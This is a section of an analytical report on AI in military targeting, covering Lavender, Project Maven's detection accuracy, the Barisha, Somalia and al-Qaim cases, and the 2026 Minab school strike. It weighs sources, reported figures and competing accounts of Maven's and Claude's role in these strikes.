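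Later publications often rely on the same testimony. The IEMed (2025) yearbook of the European Institute of the Mediterranean, a Spanish research centre, describes Lavender and the Gospel as aids to combining intelligence into target profiles. This description is more cautious than most, but it comes from the investigative reports of 2023 and 2024, so it isn't independent confirmation. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Rainer Rehak and Taylor Kate Woodcock discuss an analysis which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law, a conclusion that can be no firmer than the evidence of how the army used it.

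Some newer disclosures concern tools other than Lavender. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* describes AI audio software that helped locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, in October 2023. Israel already knew who he was and needed to find him, so the case does not test whether a program can tell militants from civilians. Internal documents that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe software aboard drones that detects and classifies targets in images. They show that the military uses AI to classify targets elsewhere, but they contain no information about the accuracy of Lavender's scores.

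Ben Daniel (2026) makes the broadest recent criticism in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. He argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. According to TRT Haber's summary of the article, by August 2026 the Israeli military had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks, and no senior officer had stood trial. These figures need confirmation, because TRT Haber belongs to Turkey's state broadcaster and the title of its summary calls the Israeli army genocidal. Even if they are right, they measure how little the military has investigated, and the case files might not include Lavender scores.

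In its statement, as updated in October 2026, the IDF still says that Lavender is a general-purpose database and that it regularly verifies the data. The statement gives no error rate, cut-off or typical review time. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

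An inquiry with access would need each attacked person's score and the cut-off used, a log of who reviewed the case and for how long, and an identification of the person made independently of the score. That identification may not exist. According to TRT Haber's summary, the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after the program marked them. If so, a misidentified civilian would appear in its records as a success, and retraining Lavender on those records would repeat the mistake.

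## Project Maven: detecting objects from the air

Project Maven, the American military's best-known AI programme, began by detecting people and vehicles in drone video and marking where they appeared. This is easier than determining whether a man belongs to Hamas, which is what officers used Lavender to do. People can check Maven's detections by looking at the video, so its mistakes are easier to count than Lavender's. But an attack can still go wrong when the detection is right, as one apparently did in Syria in 2019.

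### From drone video to a box on the screen

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a case in which five people stared at a drone feed all day and still missed a lot. Much of what is public about the programme comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people for it. A review in Lawfare, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), praises the book's neutrality but says insiders may sometimes have given Manson a curated view.

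A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who later ran Project Maven, paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. A demonstration of it impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017.

The technique is called computer vision. To build a typical detector, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of video frames and label them, and developers train a model to reproduce the boxes and labels. Given a new frame, the model proposes many boxes, each with a category and a score. The software merges overlapping boxes, discards those that score below a threshold and draws the rest on the screen.

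*Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The military introduced the models in December 2017 in Iraq and Syria and at a Somali airbase used by American special forces. Kraus reports that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one live raid, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

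Cukor also wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot and get coordinates for a strike. Google, which had been working on Maven, did not renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir built the map instead. It became the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines many sources of intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports 179 sources in 2024 for Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Detections from computer vision appear on the platform for people to confirm or reject, alongside signals intelligence and many other kinds of data. In news reports on the 2026 war with Iran, "Maven" usually means the platform, but the accuracy figures below are for the computer vision.

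### How often the detections were right

Several accuracy figures are public, mostly through secondhand sources. Military Times repeats Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Kraus repeats figures from Manson's book, as does Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes Shabibi's investigation. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* covers a separate Air Force experiment.

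| System | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First Maven models | Below 30% accurate, at times below 10% | New terrain, uncertain conditions |
| Maven in early use | More than half of detections wrong | Military operations |
| Air Force experiment, disclosed in 2021 | About 25% accurate | Unfamiliar sensor and angle |
| Maven, reported in 2024 | About 60% of objects correctly identified | Overall |
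| Human analysts, reported in 2024 | 84% correctly identified | Overall |
| Maven, reported in 2024 | Below 30% | Bad weather or poor visibility |

These numbers measure different things, so they don't form a trend. "More than half of detections wrong" means a precision below 50%, counting only the boxes that the software drew. The 60% appears to be the share of real objects that Maven identified, which also counts the ones it missed. Military Times doesn't say how many of the other 40% were missed and how many were mislabelled. An army may lose an opportunity if the software misses a truck, but it may kill a farmer if the software labels his tractor as a rocket launcher.

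The comparison with human analysts also leaves out that Maven was built because drones filmed more than analysts could watch. Suppose ten drones each film 100 vehicles, and analysts can watch only three of the feeds. At 84%, the analysts identify 252 vehicles. Software that covers all ten feeds at 60% identifies 600. If more than half its detections were wrong, as in the early days, it would also produce more than 600 false detections, and someone would have to sort the real ones from the false. Whether the army gains depends on how long the sorting takes and what happens to detections that nobody has time to check.

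Military Times connects the "below 30%" figure with bad weather and poor visibility, while Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) connects it with deserts where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. The figure supports the claim that Maven did much worse in some conditions than in others, but it is weak evidence for the exact rate in any one of them.

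All these figures are old, and the models have certainly changed since 2017, so the 60% identification rate may not apply to a 2026 model. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the American government, took over Maven's image analysis in 2023. Its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the computer vision as state of the art and highly accurate.

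Ukraine is the best-documented case of improvement. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the models were not adapted to snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the models overnight, partly on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. By May, an American army corps was frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets. With Maven's help, it sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus. These counts don't measure accuracy, and the Kyiv Independent relayed a New York Times report that Maven's results in Ukraine were mixed.

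Tanks are also an unusually favourable case. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so recognising one settles much of whether it can lawfully be attacked, but almost none of that is settled by recognising a pickup truck. Retraining on better images can help software name objects as well as analysts do, but it does not make the pickup's driver any easier to identify.

### A program that was 90% sure and 25% right

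The Air Force experiment involved a target recognition program that had performed well under ideal conditions. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, the program first received data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from a different sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. The program reported 90% confidence after the switch, but Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* quotes Simpson as saying it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

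For someone using the program, the 90% confidence score did more damage than the 25% accuracy rate. Users normally catch doubtful answers by looking again when the score is low, but these scores were high enough that a rule letting staff ignore anything below 85% would not have removed any of the wrong answers.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, although Defense One calls the change a "subtle tweak", so it is impossible to tell from Simpson's account which of them caused the collapse. The angle is a plausible cause, since a steeper view also sharply lowered the scores of radar networks trained on ATRNet-STAR. Simpson blamed the training data, and adding pictures taken from above might well have restored the program's accuracy at that angle, but it would not by itself have made the program's confidence trustworthy the next time conditions changed. His figures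 are also an official's round numbers from a talk about an experimental program, so they illustrate poor calibration more than they measure it.

### Camouflage and deception

Snow and viewing angle can change how a target looks, and enemies also change it deliberately with camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones for the front line. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more" because they are all camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, when the targets are in the open. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

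Matviyuk was speaking from experience and gave no test results. Military Times says the Pentagon's data supports his estimate, but the Pentagon's 60% figure is more than half, and it is an overall rate, not one measured against camouflage. His estimate still deserves attention because he builds such systems and has a commercial interest in making them sound better.

People can also defeat a detector by behaving in ways its training didn't cover. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, describes one such test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a detector on US Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the detector undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another covered himself in fir branches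 and walked up. Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official, so it is an anecdote about one prototype. The detector had apparently learned to recognise people by their upright walk, so it missed a moving box that would have made a human sentry suspicious.

Camouflage causes attackers to miss targets, and it can also endanger civilians, because they usually have no reason to hide. In a hypothetical district with 50 military trucks and 50 civilian ones, a detector finds 80% of each.

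| | Military trucks found | Civilian trucks found | Military share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50% |
| Military trucks camouflaged | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 33% |

Every detection in the table is correct, because every object is a truck. But once the soldiers cover their vehicles, two thirds of the trucks on the officer's screen are civilian. An officer who knows only that half of them used to be military will now be wrong more often. Lowering the detection threshold to find the hidden trucks would also add rocks and sheds to the list. Decoys cause the opposite problem, because they are built to be detected.

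Conversely, a high base rate makes even a crude detector precise. Manson describes American planning for a war with China at sea, where some people believe that a weak detector would be good enough. If commercial ships had already left an area, nearly everything still in it would be hostile, and the software would only need to find a ship, not identify it. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the assumption that the civilians have gone, which somebody has to check by other means, and the ships still there might include the attacker's own. According to Bateman and Manson, automatic target recognition aboard the American drones intended for such a war had not yet been successful, although the algorithms that developers adapted from Maven could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

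### The vehicle at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound near Barisha, in north-western Syria, where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. Helicopters attacked their vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

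*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) is The Intercept's version of Shabibi's investigation. It adds that Maven played a part in the attack, as Manson's book first revealed. Most of the American surveillance that night was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

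If this account is right, Maven worked as designed and detected a vehicle that people had missed. In a test of object detection, Barisha would count as a success. But detecting the vehicle did not show who was in it or why they were on that road.

The correct detection may still have mattered a great deal to the three men, because the vehicle might otherwise have driven past unseen. Once it was detected, the commander had to decide quickly about an unknown vehicle close to his troops, in the middle of a raid on one of the most wanted men in the world. He had reason to worry that Islamic State fighters were coming to help the target of the raid. But farm workers also use village roads at night, and a box marked "vehicle" fits either case. To tell them apart, someone would have needed to watch where the vehicle was going, look for weapons, or warn the driver and see what he did.

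The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public broadcaster, but never released the results. The evidence for the men's deaths and Barakat's injuries comes from his testimony and NPR's reporting, and the evidence for Maven's role comes from Manson's reporting. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of her book, also reports that the military used Maven in the operation, but it is not independent evidence. Shabibi's article connects the vehicle Maven detected to the one Barakat was in. The Pentagon's second review could confirm or refute that connection, and could also show what the commander knew when he gave the order.

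### Somalia before and after Maven

One attack can show how a correct detection may contribute to a death, but not how often this happens or whether Maven saves more people than it endangers. Shabibi tried to find out by comparing Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017 with those from the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows below are Airwars' figures, as Bot Mutiny reports them. The third row and the last column are calculated from those figures.

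| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore came from the extra strikes, and about 19 from the higher toll per strike. The change in the last row, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), is weak evidence that the underlying risk rose. With numbers this small, a difference of this size would occur by chance more than one time in four even if the risk had not changed.

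The larger difficulty is that the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. They confound a before-and-after comparison, because the date determines both which rules applied and whether Maven was there. Shabibi names these factors in his article and concedes that it is close to impossible to establish AI's role while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

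Both periods also mix different conditions. The looser rules already applied for about nine months of the "before" period, and the operators in Somalia had disconnected the software for an unknown part of the "after" period. A better comparison would start with April to December 2017, when the looser rules applied without Maven. If strikes and deaths had already jumped by then, the software could not have caused that jump.

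Over a longer period, the number of American strikes in Somalia also seems to have depended much more on each president's policy than on whether Maven was available. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes during Barack Obama's eight years in office, 219 during Donald Trump's first term and 51 during Joe Biden's term. Strikes fell by about three quarters under Biden, even though Maven spread through the armed forces in those years.

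Maven may still have contributed to civilian deaths. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, so it may have supplied targets for some of the extra strikes that the new rules permitted. Comparing deaths per strike would not capture that part of its effect, because a tool that made each strike slightly safer could still increase total deaths by making many more strikes possible. Airwars' counts also depend on what local people and media report. In The Intercept (2020), Airwars contended that civilian deaths might be as much as 6,800% higher than US Africa Command acknowledged. If reporting from Somalia improved between the two periods, recorded deaths would rise even if actual deaths did not.

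The Somali data also cannot support the claim that Maven made strikes more precise. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Deaths per strike might have risen even more without Maven, but nothing in the data suggests this.

In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who wrote that the ten would still be alive if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. A Google engineer who had opposed the project complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus answers that AI can spot civilians whom analysts overlook, and the person in the bushes suggests that this is possible. Such a detector would help a crew that has failed to see a child beside a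 car, but not one that has seen the car and is wrong about the driver.

The Pentagon could test these claims by comparing strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, in the same region and in the same months. It would have to account for operators who use the software mainly in difficult cases.

### The student killed in Iraq in 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. After an investigation, Airwars and The Independent concluded in March 2026 that he appeared to be the first civilian the American military had officially acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike.

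The military does accept that it killed him. A Defense Department review acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes, and his family received a letter of condolence dated January 2025. Airwars, however, records that the military admitted two civilian deaths in the al-Qaim attack.

AI's role in the operation as a whole is also fairly well established. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. But she was referring to more than 85 targets, and it is unknown whether Maven found the one in al-Qaim. When the reporters asked, a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. If the second answer is true, the first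 means only that the investigators found no record of AI. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, says investigators have not looked into the technology behind a target.

Even if Maven picked the target, nothing public suggests it made a mistake. Tawfeeq, in *'We hold the US responsible,' says brother of Iraqi student killed*, reported for CNN that an Iranian-backed militia was storing weapons in three houses that the aircraft hit. The family believed a secondary explosion killed al-Rawi, and his eldest brother said rockets from the store kept firing for hours. The brother later told Airwars that the strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. If the first account is correct, a detector that marked the houses as a weapons store would have been right, and the failure would have been not knowing who was nearby or giving their presence too little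 weight. The second account doesn't explain what was in the car or why it was attacked.

The evidence therefore does not establish that he was the first such victim. The military acknowledged a death but has never acknowledged that AI contributed to it. In 2025, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The military could make future cases easier to settle by including that disclosure in the strike record, so that investigators would at least know which deaths to examine.

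## Minab: a school still listed as a military site

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. American military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. After the al-Qaim strike, the military said it could not tell whether AI had helped to find the target. There is good evidence that the Minab target passed through the Maven Smart System, but the record was already wrong before it entered that system.

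The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies mainly on anonymous officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who said they could share only part of what they knew.

### What hit the school, and how many died

The strike came at about 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawk long-range cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that the news site Drop Site obtained pictures of missile fragments, and that an independent weapons inspector said all the fragments appeared to come from Tomahawks.

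President Trump said in March that Iran might have Tomahawks too, but no American official has offered evidence for this, according to the Reuters investigation *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, in The Business Standard. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the school site.

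Counts of the dead differ. Of those below, the prosecutor's comes from Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*, Amnesty International's and Iranian state media's come from Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, and the United Nations' comes from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

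| Who gave the figure | Total killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 |

The highest figure is probably a mistake. Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, reports 168 people killed, including teachers, staff and relatives. Someone may have counted all 168 as children and then added the teachers again. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed and almost matches the UN's. It includes 73 boys and 47 girls aged 7 to 12, 26 teachers and seven parents.

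### How the record went out of date

In satellite images from 2013, the school and the IRGC base shared one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground. The school was less than 100 yards from the base. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that it had a website and active social media accounts.

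An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them in a digital tool that was not linked to the main database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier newspaper report on the inquiry, says staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), overseen by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected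 to the official one.

A database keeps a label until somebody changes it, so outdated labels accumulate even when few sites change use. If one military site in 1,000 became civilian each year, a list of 1,000 sites left unchecked for ten years would contain about ten civilian sites still labeled as military. The real rate for Iranian sites is unknown.

Old satellite images may have hidden the error. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because an image that old in 2026 would be from about 2019, when the walls and the football pitch were already there. Either the image was older than reported, or it did show the building and nobody recognised it as a school. A newer image would have solved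 the first problem but not necessarily the second.

The site had also been a low priority until shortly before the war. Iran's navy had not historically been a top concern for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). Few people therefore had reason to maintain the site's record. Trump then made the navy a leading target of the war, to stop it from interfering with shipping.

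### Warnings and optional checks

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack at the start, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials in the inquiry told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets.

CNN reported in July that analysts tried to update the records before the war but could not finish. They started with mobile and more dangerous targets, which left fixed sites like the one in Minab largely unchecked. CNN's sources also said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old information, and that commanders set them aside to move quickly. One source described the information as "obviously old". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's findings for the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

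Starting with mobile targets makes sense, because a missile launcher can move in an hour. But a building's use can change even when its location doesn't. The coordinates for Minab were apparently still accurate, but the category attached to them was wrong.

Target vetting, the check on the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone began vetting them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts.

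A further check used computer vision to compare new satellite images with old ones. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a report for the news site Semafor, writes that human reviewers normally look over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request this comparison if they notice an anomaly. But a reviewer who sees only a current image and the label "IRGC" may not notice that anything has changed, and so has no reason to request the comparison that would reveal it. It is not known whether anyone requested it for Minab.

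More reviewers don't help much if they all rely on the same record. Suppose five people check a target and each has an even chance of missing an error. If they work from separate evidence, all five will miss it in only one case in 32. If they all read one record that omits the school, they can all miss it for the same reason, and a sixth reader probably would too.

### What Maven contributed

In March, Semafor published the first detailed account of AI's role. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, largely blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists rather than AI. Semafor's Albergotti explains that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years.

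The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September agreed that the underlying intelligence was outdated. But they also said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

These staff seem to have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that a record was sound. That inference holds only if the software would have warned them about a bad record. If Maven had no function for detecting stale records, it would have shown a ten-year-old record without a warning, just as it would a current one.

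This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders had warnings and disregarded them. The two accounts could describe different people or different software, since it is unclear whether the target-development platform with the alerts was part of Maven. They could also describe different stages, with staff relying on one program to find problems while their superiors dismissed problems another had found. Both depend on anonymous sources. If CNN is right, more warnings would not have been enough.

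Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that goes into its platform or for finding flaws in the intelligence. It also said there was no evidence that its software caused the error. People familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, and added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Palantir has an obvious interest in this question, but its statement is consistent with the officials' account. Maven may have worked as specified while its users relied on it for a check that it did not perform.

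Some headlines overstate how clear it is that Maven recommended the school site. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that it did. The passage in the Los Angeles Times says more cautiously that staff fed the site, still classified as an IRGC facility, into Maven with other potential targets, and that it "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". The recommendation could have come from the software, the staff using it or both. Maven probably had some part in it, because people in the inquiry said that it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, including assessing how well each target fitted the operation's aims.

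A recommendation from Maven would in any case have added no new evidence that the site was military. The planners wanted to hit the IRGC's navy, and the database listed the site as an IRGC naval facility. Any program or person ranking targets by those two facts would have put it near the top. A reviewer may mistake the high ranking for further evidence that the label is correct, even though the ranking was based on that label.

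### Conflicting accounts of Claude

Maven also uses Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to requests. Reports disagree about what Claude did in the Iran campaign.

| Source | Claude's reported role |
|---|---|
| The New York Times | Does not directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify points of interest |
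| Albergotti | Scans and summarises relevant documents |
| Military Times | Ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes |
| The Decoder | Suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day |

The first three can be reconciled, because a model that summarises documents about possible targets might also help to rank them, and neither task requires it to create a target. The fourth goes further and conflicts with the New York Times. It may be a garbled version of two other figures, neither of which is a count of Claude's suggestions. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time.

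Anthropic sued the Pentagon in a dispute over limits on military use of its products. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Anthropic said in the lawsuit that the military "reportedly" launched the attack on Iran with the help of the company's tools. The word "reportedly" suggests that Anthropic was repeating press accounts, not confirming them. The investigators examined whether any AI model was to blame for the mistaken targeting, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic's model, Claude, processed the Minab record. If it did, its summary could easily have repeated the old classification.

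### A missing fact about the present

The error at Minab came from a change in the facts that the record did not reflect. The IRGC label was apparently true of the whole compound when somebody first entered the label, and being an IRGC naval base is a good reason to consider a place a military objective. This is a different kind of failure from that of the radar networks that recognised vehicles by the grass. Nobody has suggested that a classifier mistook the school's walls or playground for those of a base.

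The two kinds of failure differ in whether correcting one record would fix them. A network that relies on grass will keep making mistakes after its users correct one label. Military experts told Albergotti that the Minab site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. That required changing one entry, which training a program on thousands more pictures of Iranian bases would not have done.

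A government analyst had recorded seven years earlier that the site was a school, but this information was missing from the targeting decision. Similarly, in the Vincennes case, the correct altitude was on a screen while the captain heard a false one. At Minab the information had been on record for years rather than minutes, and the people who needed it may not have known that another system held it.

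Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker who doubted automatic targeting of camouflaged vehicles, thought the problem at Minab was the short distance between the school and the base, though he had no inside knowledge. The distance helps to explain how both ended up under one label. But Common Dreams reports that the UN mission determined the school was "the intended point of impact", so the missiles apparently went where the planners had aimed them rather than missing the base.

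### Whether AI could have prevented it

Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can take in much more information than analysts can. He thinks a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. The facts support part of this argument. The walls were visible from space, Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and it was marked on Google Maps, according to 24ur's *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian news report.

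However, the school is much easier to find after the strike, when everyone knows which building to look for. A program used before the war would have had to search every target and would have found many harmless changes. In the earlier list of 1,000 sites, ten have turned civilian. Suppose that software comparing old and new images flags all ten, along with 400 bases that have built a wall or a new roof in the past decade. Only about 2% of the flagged sites would be civilian. If each takes half an hour to check, checking all 410 would take 205 hours, or roughly ten hours for a team of 20.

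Spending ten hours on checks would be reasonable if it prevented ten strikes on civilians, but commanders have to allow the time. According to CNN's sources, they were unwilling to wait for checks on records that already carried warnings. Software can reduce the work by putting the most suspicious sites first, but somebody still has to hold back a strike until the check is finished.

A web search could show what a building is for, for example by finding a school's website, whereas comparing images may show only that the site has changed. Some targeting experts favour automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any conflict. The search would miss a clinic with no online presence, so an empty result should never count as proof that a site is military. An enemy could also post a false listing to protect a base. Trusting that listing would lead to an extra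 check or, at worst, a missed target, whereas ignoring a true one could lead to the deaths of many children in a school.

A person with an internet connection could have found the school without AI, and one analyst had already noticed the changes in images. AI's advantage would be speed, as it might check a thousand sites in the time analysts need for a few. The Pentagon could test this by running such software on the full target list, using only information available on 27 February, and counting the civilian sites it identifies and its false alarms.

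Palantir has since built something of this kind. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that new functions in Maven recheck the underlying intelligence, look for facts that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The same person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. There are no public figures for how many targets they have checked or how many of their flags were correct, and it is not publicly known whether they would have flagged Minab. Their value also depends on which data Maven can access. If the analyst's note were still in an unconnected system, the functions could detect the school from images or public sources but could not find the note.

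### Cuts to civilian protection

The Pentagon had built up a staff whose job included asking which civilians were near a target. After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the Biden administration expanded efforts to prevent civilian deaths, and in 2022 the Pentagon launched its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response strategy, which called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

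About 200 people once worked on the programme. Bloomberg's sources say that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a few posts.

No member of that team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine in recent years. Officials in the inquiry blamed the staff cuts and a separate decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Restoring the ten posts would therefore not have been enough unless commanders also let the team see the targets.

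It is uncertain whether the old team would have caught the error. With 1,000 targets for the first day, ten people would have had 100 each. But someone mapping the civilian surroundings of a base would naturally look at the school next door, even without first doubting the label. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. Some of them had worked in this field, but they were judging the programme's general effect, not its likely effect at Minab.

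### The UN's finding

In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran said that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target. It judged that this failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

News reports name different crimes. Hindustan Times quotes a finding of "indiscriminate attacks", but its article covers both Minab and a strike in Lamerd, where tungsten pellets hit a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. That finding may apply mainly to the scattered pellets at Lamerd. EconoTimes quotes the finding for Minab as "making a civilian object the object of an attack", which fits the mission's view that the school was the intended point of impact.

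The mission's report is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The duty to verify is still the part of the law that applies most directly to an outdated database. Ignorance of the school would be a stronger defence if the information had been hard to get, but the wall was visible in commercial images, the school had an online presence, and an American analyst had recorded the changes.

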